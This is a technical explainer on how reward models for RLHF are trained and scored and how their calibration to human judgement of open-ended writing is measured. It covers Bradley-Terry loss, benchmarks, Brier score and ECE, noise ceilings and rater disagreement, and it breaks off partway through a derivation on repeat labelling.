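# Reward model scores and human judgement of open-ended, creative and value-laden writing: where they diverge and how the gap is measured

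## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers train it on records of human choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language model that writes the answers. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a prompt asks for a sum or a fact, the score can be checked against the correct answer. Open-ended prompts have many acceptable answers and no single correct one, so their scores can't be checked this way. Two readers can disagree about a poem or a contested moral question without either being mistaken, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score. How closely these scores can follow human judgement, and how to measure this, are open research questions.

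*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers in the 2010s rewarded translation and summarisation systems for sharing words with a reference text, which could produce text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF for games and robotics in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, and researchers used it to train InstructGPT in 2022.

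### From two answers to a training example

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, includes the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Most models compare time to a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompt on 15 newer models. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver (some answers offered several comparisons). Suppose a developer samples two answers to this prompt. Answer A is "Time is like a river, always flowing in one direction", a real output of the open model Tulu 3.1 8B reproduced in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026). Answer B compares time to a pickpocket.

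*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample two answers to each prompt from this model and ask a rater which is better. They store the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as a preference pair. The pair doesn't record why the rater chose that answer or what a second rater would have chosen. As *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) stresses, a binary choice shows which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly, so a rater who barely preferred the chosen answer leaves the same record as one who loathed the rejected answer.

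The reward model itself often begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra linear layer on top that turns the network's final internal state into a number. To learn from choices, it needs an assumption that links numbers to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores:

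$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the untrained network happens to give the river 1.2 and the pickpocket 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that 69% of choices will go to the river. The rater chose the pickpocket, an outcome to which the model gave 31%. Training minimises the average surprise at such outcomes, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

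$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss for this pair is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. If the rater had chosen the river, it would have been 0.37. Each training step raises the pickpocket's score relative to the river's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so confident mistakes change the network most.

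With many raters per pair, the same loss is lowest when the score gap reflects how the raters split. If 60 out of 100 people chose the pickpocket metaphor, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the network has to estimate the split from raters' choices on similar pairs. Even a perfect fit is ambiguous, because a gap of zero could mean that all 100 people were indifferent between the two metaphors or that they had clear preferences but split evenly.

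### Why raw scores do not compare across prompts

The formula and the loss depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to the time prompt changes no predicted choice. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule: two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by some $f(x)$, a quantity that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Statisticians who rank a fixed set of items remove this ambiguity by adding a constraint. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, forces the scores to sum to zero. Some RLHF developers likewise normalise scores so that they average zero on each prompt.

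Without such a step, the overall level of the scores on a prompt is a by-product of the network. In the classical setting, the statistician estimates a separate strength for each item from that item's comparisons, whereas a reward model scores every prompt and answer with one set of weights. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points to this difference in explaining why existing theory does not carry over directly. The shared weights may well give levels some regularity from prompt to prompt, but each preference pair contains only one prompt, so no pair tests that regularity. If a slogan written for one prompt scores 3.0 and a metaphor written for another scores 1.2, the scores are no reason to call the slogan better. Gaps between answers to the same prompt can be compared across prompts if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. A gap of 0.8 then means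 a 69% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whichever the prompt.

Comparing two language models by their average score is safe when both answered the same prompts, because each prompt's offset cancels. It is less safe to pool answers to many prompts and correlate their raw scores with human ratings, because the offsets add variation unrelated to the raters' judgements.

### Three uses of a score

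The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Per-prompt offsets in the scores don't affect the choice, since all n answers share the prompt. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a very good answer, but also more likely to contain one that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, plotted results for up to 32 samples per prompt, and on a set of programming tasks many reward models picked worse answers as the batch grew.

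In reinforcement learning the score changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. The quantity that the new model $\pi$ should maximise is

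$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

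The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is proportional to the answer's starting probability times the exponential of its score over $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same offset to every answer's score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the offset again cancels.

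Summing over every possible text takes too much computation, so nobody computes $Z(x)$ directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $r$, which expresses the score through the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the resulting language model is also an implicit reward model.

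The remaining use of reward models is evaluation, in which a developer scores a finished model's answers to find out how good the model is. An older literature calls tools that do this job evaluation metrics. Gehrmann argues that researchers working on reward models and on evaluation metrics build the same thing under different names and rarely read each other's work. In one of his checks, CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two translations in hard English-to-Chinese cases 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

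### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The network described so far, which maps an answer straight to a number, is a scalar reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used recent family of eight such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Calling these pairs "human preference data" needs some qualification, because people verified only a small core of the labels, under a strict protocol. Language models used those examples to label further pairs, and a last, much larger stage filtered and labelled pairs with no human involvement. The pipeline also recorded how controversial each pair was, to keep the collection varied, but the loss received only one winner per pair.

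A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) lists RM-R1, JudgeLRM and FARE among current examples, along with models such as RubricRM that first set explicit criteria and then judge by them. An LLM judge also produces text, but it is an ordinary language model prompted to rate or compare answers, with no special training for the task. The literature does not always keep the two terms separate, and *RMGAP* (2026) classes general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 as generative reward models. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) runs its generative scorers in two ways, once scoring each answer and once selecting the best of the set. A selection does not show how much better the chosen answer is, so it cannot be used in the formulas above without further work.

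No kind of scorer is far ahead on standard tests. One such test, RM-Bench, measures how well a scorer detects small errors and resists the influence of style. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 scored 82.6 on it, the generative RM-R1, which is four times as large, scored 83.9, and GPT-4o as a judge scored 73.1.

### How developers test a reward model

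Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. *RewardBench* (2024) turned this test into a public benchmark of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Within about a year the best models scored above 90%, and a higher score no longer meant that a reward model was better elsewhere.

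*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the scorer must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. The best scalar model in the published table, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other test sets, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The link was much weaker when reward models were used for PPO training. Those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

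Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, draws more directly on ordinary users' preferences. One part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The other part has 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and 32 sampled answers to each. The group then used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, and collected 12,190 new votes on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on the original human votes predicted how well its trained copy did in the new votes better than any other measure they tried. Even the best accuracy was low, however. In 2024 the top scorer, a panel of LLM judges, agreed with 68.6% of the human votes, and the Qwen3-based Skywork model reached 70.6% a year later. Both benchmarks are now part of the usual test suite, for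 instance in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026).

When a scorer agrees with 70% of Arena votes, the other 30% may be errors by the scorer or differences between voters, and a single vote per pair is not enough to tell which. Suppose 25 people judge the two metaphors, and 14 prefer the pickpocket and 11 the river. A test that keeps only the majority label gives no credit to a scorer that ranks the river first, although 11 of the 25 people agree with it, and full credit to one that ranks the pickpocket first, whether its margin implies a 56% majority or a 99% one. If the label is instead the vote of one person drawn at random, no scorer can expect to match more than 56% of the labels on pairs like this.

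The design of both benchmarks makes this worse for open-ended writing. PPE excludes tied votes from its accuracy figure, which removes the cases where a voter had no preference. It also reports a Brier score, which penalises overconfidence, but computes it against the ranking of the 20 competing language models, so the score doesn't measure disagreement over a particular poem. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because they regard them as subjective, and constructed the rejected answers to be wrong. Their Focus domain includes writing requests, but the rejected texts are answers to a subtly altered prompt. The leading Skywork model's score of 98.4% on this domain is evidence that it can identify a text that misses the request, but hardly any evidence about how it chooses between two good ones.

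The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 comes closest to an exception. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer does well if it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. This penalises arbitrary favourites among the correct answers. But red and green are equally correct for everyone, while some people may clearly prefer the river and others the pickpocket, and the domain has no human votes that could show such a division. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) removes these prompts because they do not fit a test in which the judge must name one best response.

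## What calibration to human judgement means and how to measure it

Accuracy on preference pairs measures only one kind of agreement with people. Anyone who claims that scores match human judgement therefore has to say whether they match people's ranking of the answers, their average rating, the share who prefer each answer, or the full distribution of opinion.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that work on RLHF uses the term more loosely. Recommender-system researchers apply it to scores that match a user's underlying liking for an item. Four senses of calibration matter for reward models.

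| Sense | What has to agree | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The scorer's ranking of the answers and people's ranking | Accuracy on preference pairs, Spearman correlation |
| Mean rating | The score and the average human rating, so that equally rated answers get equal scores | Pearson correlation, score gaps between equally rated answers |
| Share of raters | The predicted preference probability and the share of people who prefer that answer | Brier score, calibration error |
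| Full distribution | The predicted and the actual proportion of people who give each rating | Total variation, log score |

Spearman correlation converts scores and ratings to ranks before correlating them, so it ignores how far apart the scores or ratings are. The share of raters who prefer an answer depends on the population they are drawn from. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define this share as the probability that a random annotator from that population prefers the answer. For example, the share who prefer a slogan can differ between teenagers and their parents.

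### Passing one test and failing another

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of judges prefers one answer to another, the corresponding score gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With 25 judges, a 13 to 12 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.08, and a 24 to 1 split to about 3.18. If a scorer gets both gaps right and we multiply all its scores by ten, the order of the answers and the accuracy stay the same, but the predicted share rises from 52% to 69% for the close pair and from 96% to practically 100% for the lopsided one. If we divide the scores by ten instead, the predicted share for the lopsided pair falls to 58%.

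Rescaling can also improve a scorer's calibration without changing its accuracy. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a single number, which developers fit on held-out data. When Li and colleagues applied it to the language model Gemma-2-9B as a judge, agreement with the majority of raters stayed at 80.7% while the calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083. The raters were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash playing assigned personas, so the result doesn't show how well Gemma predicts human judgement.

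A scorer can also rank texts in roughly the right order but give them the wrong ratings. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared several LLM judges with experts on 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated by three experts. For relevance, the judge G-Eval reached a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the experts' median ratings, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25. Alpha measures agreement on the ratings themselves, corrected for chance, so it is lower when a judge uses the scale differently from people, even if the judge's ranking is fair. Mistral Large 2, another judge, had a correlation of 0.56 for coherence. It never gave the lowest rating and hardly ever gave the highest, although the experts' median was the highest rating for over 24% of the summaries.

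A scorer can match mean ratings and still mispredict the share of raters who prefer one text to another. Suppose everyone rates the river metaphor 3 out of 5, while two in three people rate the pickpocket metaphor 4 and the third rates it 1. Both average 3, so a scorer that tracks the mean gives them equal scores, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies an even split. But if people prefer whatever they rate higher, two in three prefer the pickpocket, and the score gap should be 0.69 instead of zero. A developer who wants a single score therefore has to decide whether it should represent mean ratings or the share of raters who prefer each text.

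The mean also doesn't show how much raters disagree. An answer that half the raters score 5 and half score 1 has the same mean as one that everyone scores 3. This may not matter much for a product description, but it matters more for a poem or a view on a contested moral question, where raters either strongly like or strongly dislike the first answer and are all lukewarm about the second.

Some patterns of preference are beyond any single score. Let three raters give points to three metaphors for time:

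| | River | Pickpocket | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The river beats the pickpocket by 2 to 1, the pickpocket beats the weaver by 2 to 1, and the weaver beats the river by 2 to 1. Each rater is perfectly consistent, yet the majority goes round in a circle. A scalar score would have to put the river above the pickpocket, the pickpocket above the weaver and the weaver above the river. In Bradley-Terry terms each of the three gaps should be ln 2, or 0.69, but gaps around a closed loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three metaphors the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is 17 percentage points off each time. (Three separate scorers, one per rater, would reproduce the votes, which is the idea behind calibrating an ensemble.)

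Knowing the full distribution of ratings doesn't help either. Every column of the table contains one 3, one 2 and one 1, so the three metaphors have identical distributions. A model could reproduce all three perfectly and still be unable to predict a single 2 to 1 vote, because the votes depend on which rater gave which rating, and separate distributions for each answer don't include that information.

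The reverse failure is also possible. Thies and colleagues construct a population in which all six rankings of three items are equally common, so people split evenly on every pair. Their hypothetical model puts a third of its probability on one ranking, a third on the exact opposite ranking and a twelfth on each of the other four. The model is right about every pair, but it describes two opposing camps that do not exist. Calibration in a higher one of the four senses therefore does not guarantee calibration in the lower ones, and anyone claiming calibration in one sense has to measure that sense directly.

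### Scoring a predicted share

For predictions about a pair, the Brier score is the simplest measure. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that a rater prefers A, and let $y$ be 1 if the rater does and 0 if not. The score for that vote is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. If the true share is $p^*$, the average over many votes is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = p^*(1-p^*) + (p-p^*)^2$$

The second term is the model's error. The first comes from disagreement between people, and no model can remove it. For a 13 to 12 split it is 0.25, so the expected score is 0.25 for a model that predicts 52% and 0.47 for one that predicts 99%. For a 24 to 1 split the first term is only 0.04. So a Brier score above zero does not prove bad calibration, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also notes.

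The floor is the same for every model tested on the same votes, so it cancels in a comparison of two models, and one vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs. Measuring how far a model is from perfect requires the floor itself, which two independent votes per pair can estimate. Two random raters disagree with probability $2p^*(1-p^*)$, which is twice the floor, so if they disagree on 40% of pairs, the estimated floor is 0.20.

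Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the forecaster's approach. The tester sorts pairs into $M$ bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often raters made that choice:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*RewardUQ* (2026) defines a reward model as calibrated if, among all pairs with predicted probability $p$, raters choose the predicted answer in a fraction $p$ of them. If a bin's predictions average 75% but raters chose the favoured answer in 60% of its pairs, the bin contributes 15 points to the calibration error, weighted by its share of all $N$ pairs.

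Calibration is a weaker requirement than being right about each pair. If the tester lists the two answers of every pair in random order, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions give no information about which answer people prefer. Averaging over raters can also hide errors. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group like a slogan better than its rival, a prediction of 50% is calibrated overall but off by 40 percentage points for each group. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) therefore requires calibration within each group of people who share a value perspective.

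ECE can be meaningless if it is calculated from the predicted probability of the chosen answer in each preference pair. That answer has won in every record, so, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) explains, only a model that always predicts 100% could reach zero error. Shuffling the two answers first avoids this.

The other mistake is to treat the majority vote as the correct answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an oracle that reports the actual vote shares. When 60 people in 100 choose a label, the oracle is 60% confident, but the majority label always counts as correct, so its confidence looks 40 points too low. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the time. If the oracle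 were scored against individual votes, its 60% predictions would be right 60% of the time.

Two published tests of reward model calibration treat one answer or quality grade as correct. They measure whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being correct, which may have little to do with how people divide over two good poems. In the first, Thies and colleagues turned the scores of models on RewardBench 2 into probabilities of choosing the best of four answers. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was imperfect and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. In the second, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the best model had higher accuracy on RewardBench than the untuned baseline (90.9% against 69.6%) and lower expected calibration error (5.2% against 26.7%).

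### Scoring a predicted spread

To test the full distribution, the scorer must produce a probability for each possible rating, which a single number does not supply without further assumptions. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, use three measures of the distance between predicted probabilities $p_k$ and observed proportions $q_k$:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k| \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

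Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the raters give an answer 5 and half give it 1. A model that predicts 3 for everyone has a TV of 1, the worst possible, although its mean is right. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the five ratings has a TV of 0.6 and a log score of 1.61, where the best possible log score is 0.69. The model that predicts only 3s has an infinite log score because it gives zero probability to ratings that occurred, so in practice researchers clip probabilities just above zero. Neither measure accounts for the order of the ratings. A prediction of half 4s and half 2s also has a TV of 1, although most readers would call it a better guess than all 3s. Measures built on cumulative proportions, such as the earth mover's distance, are smaller when the predicted ratings are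 closer to the actual ones.

Another weakness of TV is that it favours overconfident predictions when there are few raters. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the tester has one vote per pair. Predicting the true share of 60% gives an average TV of 0.48, while predicting 100% gives a better average of 0.40. The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true share gives the best expected score. This does not hold for TV measured against a single vote, although Baan and colleagues claim that TV is also proper. With their 100 votes per item, the distortion is small.

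In the experiment, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which looks excellent, but the average TV from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The rescaled model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer perfect ones.

Accuracy can be just as uninformative about how well a model matches the spread of human ratings. Bisharat and colleagues trained models to grade the severity of cyberbullying in comments, with five ratings per comment. One model learned from majority labels alone and another from majority labels softened towards the neighbouring grades. Their macro-F1 scores, a form of accuracy that gives each grade equal weight, were similar at 0.685 and 0.695. Their Brier scores against the human ratings differed much more, at 0.294 and 0.167 (lower is better). A 12-parameter adjustment to the first model's output lowered its Brier score to 0.144 and left macro-F1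 almost unchanged. Even a model that exactly predicted how all possible annotators would divide could not get below about 0.069 on this dataset, because five ratings are a small and noisy sample of opinion.

With only two or three ratings per answer, the observed proportions are too imprecise to compare answer by answer. Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping answers by their median human rating and pooling all the ratings in each group. They then measure the distance between the human and machine distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They acknowledge that errors on individual answers can cancel within a group, so they recommend using this measure to supplement others.

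### How many raters are enough

Studies commonly use three raters per item, which is too few to show much about disagreement. If the population is evenly split over a pair, three random raters will still all agree a quarter of the time. The standard error of an observed share is $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)/n}$, which for an even split is 0.29 with 3 raters and 0.10 with 25. The table also gives the reliability of the mean rating and the noise ceiling when two individual raters' ratings correlate at only 0.1.

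| Raters per item | Chance of unanimity if opinion is evenly split | Standard error of a share near one half | Reliability of the mean rating | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 25 | almost 0% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Even 25 raters give only a rough estimate. A 14 to 11 vote for the pickpocket puts its share at 56%, with a 95% interval from roughly 37% to 75%, so the vote doesn't show that most people prefer it. Distinguishing a true share of 56% from an even split takes around 270 raters.

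A tester needs many votes on a particular poem to make a claim about that poem, but can estimate a model's average calibration from thousands of pairs with one or two votes each. For a fixed budget, more pairs usually cover more kinds of writing. The 12-parameter map of Bisharat and colleagues reached the same Brier score whether they fitted it to one rating per comment or to all five, because it only had to learn a pattern common to the whole dataset.

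### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Correlations with a mean rating have an upper limit below 1 whenever the mean comes from a limited number of people. The mean's reliability is the correlation expected between the average ratings of two independent groups, each with that many raters.

Testers rarely have two full groups, so they split the one they have. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how real images look to people, describes the usual procedure. One divides the ratings at random into two halves, averages them per item within each half, correlates the two sets of averages and repeats this over many random splits. The result is too low for the full group, because each half contains only half the ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If $r_1$ is the reliability of a single rating, the mean of $n$ ratings has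 reliability

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1}$$

Setting $r_1$ to the split-half correlation and $n$ to 2 gives the reliability of the full set of ratings. If the halves correlate at 0.50, the full set has an implied reliability of 0.67.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability. A perfect model's scores contain no noise, so they correlate better with one group's ratings than a second group's noisy ratings would. Suppose real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and a single rating adds noise with a variance of 9. The reliability of one rating is 1/10. Averaging three ratings cuts the noise variance to 3, which gives a reliability of 1/4 and a ceiling of 0.50. With 25 ratings, the noise variance is 0.36, the reliability is 0.74 and the ceiling is about 0.86. *SCRIBE* (2026) computed ceilings both from the correlation between single raters and from split halves,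 and the results agreed to within 0.005.

A single-rater reliability of 0.1 is low but plausible. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated 0.138 for ratings of how safe a street looks. Its model correlated with human ratings at only 0.262, about 35% of the estimated ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found a reliability of 0.371 for trained raters judging language learners' fluency. Neither number transfers to stories or slogans, so anyone testing a reward model on writing has to estimate reliability from the ratings of that writing.

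The Spearman-Brown formula assumes equally many ratings per item and equally noisy items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with sample variance $s_i^2$, the noise in its average is $s_i^2/m_i$. Subtracting the mean of these values from the variance of the item averages leaves the variance of the true values, and the ceiling is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\bar y)-\text{mean}(s_i^2/m_i)}{\text{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

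Cumlin split the raters in four datasets of speech, films and music into two groups and used one group's ratings to predict the correlation with the other. For films, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73. A standard reliability coefficient gave 0.90, probably because some films had 5 ratings and others several hundred. He advises having at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. He also found that a common shortcut, comparing half the raters with the full group, overstates agreement because the full group includes that half. For one speech dataset, the shortcut gave a correlation of 0.72, while two separate halves correlated at only 0.30.

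"Human ceiling" can refer to several quantities, and their values can differ widely. In the fluency study, a perfect model could correlate at 0.99 with the consensus of 80 raters, while a single trained rater correlated with that consensus at about 0.6. A model at 0.7 would beat the typical rater and still be far from the limit. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) used single raters' agreement with the aggregate as its upper bound and warned that models might exceed it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both a single-rater figure and the reliability of the mean rating, but it uses that reliability as the bound instead of its square root. With three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.1, this would put the limit at 0.25 instead of 0.5, and a good model could exceed it.

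If an LLM judge's ratings vary from run to run, the noise lowers the ceiling on their correlation with human ratings to the square root of the product of human and model reliability. With a human reliability of 0.25 and a model reliability of 0.80, the ceiling is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for a perfectly consistent judge. The ceiling also falls when all the answers in a test are of similar quality (range restriction).

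A noise ceiling, however it is estimated, applies only to predictions of the mean rating. The calculation treats every difference between raters as noise, whether a rater misread the poem or dislikes rhyme. A model with data on each rater's taste could predict individual ratings more accurately than the mean rating does. Even if a model reaches the ceiling, it may still be wrong about how raters' opinions are split.

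### How disagreement distorts comparisons with people

Researchers often judge an automatic scorer by whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This comparison makes the scorer look better than it is when people disagree a lot. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs that each had five human labels. Across one dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the human raters and 0.72 between the model and the human majority, so the model looked as good as a person. On the 16% of items with the most disagreement, alpha was 0.04 among the raters and 0.37 between the model and the majority. On the 58% where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among the raters and 0.83 between the model and the majority.

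They conclude that noisy labels create an illusion of human-level judging. The argument needs some care, because choosing unanimous items makes human agreement perfect by construction, and a majority label is easier to match than a single person's. But the model still gave a different label on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed, which the overall figure of 0.72 did not show. Their simulation with a random labeller shows how the illusion arises. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third label must match one of them, even if it is random. The more such items a test contains, the better random labels compare with human ones.

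Chance correction can distort in the other direction. In 26 comparisons of answers from the models Alpaca and GPT-3.5 where all human raters agreed, GPT-4 as a judge picked the same winner as the raters 85% of the time, yet its alpha was −0.05. The raters had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of these cases, so always choosing GPT-3.5 would have matched them more often than GPT-4 did. Alpha largely discounts agreement that could come from always choosing the same model.

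Noise in the target ratings also makes good scorers look poor. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of ten LLM judges to predict ratings from 14 personas simulated by a language model. The combination explained 57.5% of the variance when the target was the rating of one randomly chosen persona, and 69.5% when it was the average of all 14. The judges' scores were no better in the second case, but the target was steadier. Averaging would also make real people's ratings steadier, though perhaps to a different degree.

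### What a sound test should report

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic evaluation, finds that studies validate their metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human ratings of uneven quality.

 

Where one of the works that *The illusion of a perfect metric* covers computed confidence intervals for correlations on summaries, they were wide. A correlation of 0.4 with "human judgement" means little until the reader knows whose judgement it was and how repeatable. At a minimum, a test of a reward model on open-ended writing should give:

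- who the raters were, what question they answered, how many rated each answer or pair, and what happened to ties, preferably with the individual ratings;
- which sense of calibration the claim concerns, with a measure that fits it (for a share of raters, the Brier score on individual votes and its floor);
- how raw scores became probabilities or ratings, and on what data the testers fitted any rescaling;
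- the reliability of the human ratings and the noise ceiling, with the performance of a single rater as a separate figure;
- results by level of rater agreement, with the number of items at each level;
- the results of trivial scorers, such as one that predicts 50% for every pair;
- confidence intervals that allow for the choice of both prompts and raters, since a new set of either would change the result.

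## Disagreement between raters as error, ambiguity or taste

A noise ceiling treats every difference between raters as noise. But if 14 of 25 people prefer the pickpocket metaphor and 11 prefer the river, some may have misclicked, some may have understood the request differently, and some may like river imagery. Developers would want to correct the misclicks and clarify the request, but the taste for river imagery is part of what they are trying to measure. The vote count alone can't separate these causes. The table gives a test case for each of five causes of disagreement. All the cases except the two river sentences come from published datasets of human ratings.

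| Cause | Test case | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | An answer only repeats the prompt, and a rater still gives it a middling score | The rater corrects the score when asked again, and also fails on other easy items |
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the server in prose, the other shows a command prompt | The split shrinks once the prompt states what the user wants |
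| Near-identical answers | "Time is a river that flows one way" and "Time is a river, flowing in one direction" | Raters choose "tie" if they can, and otherwise often switch sides when asked again |
| Taste in style | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | Raters repeat their choices and show the same taste on other poems, even when the prompt is clear |
| Values | One answer lists acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, the other says there are none | Raters repeat their choices, which follow their moral or professional views |

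### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labelling separates stable choices from unsteady ones. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular rater picks the pickpocket on any one occasion, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over all raters. Two different raters disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. One rater, asked twice, gives two different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$. Averaging over raters gives

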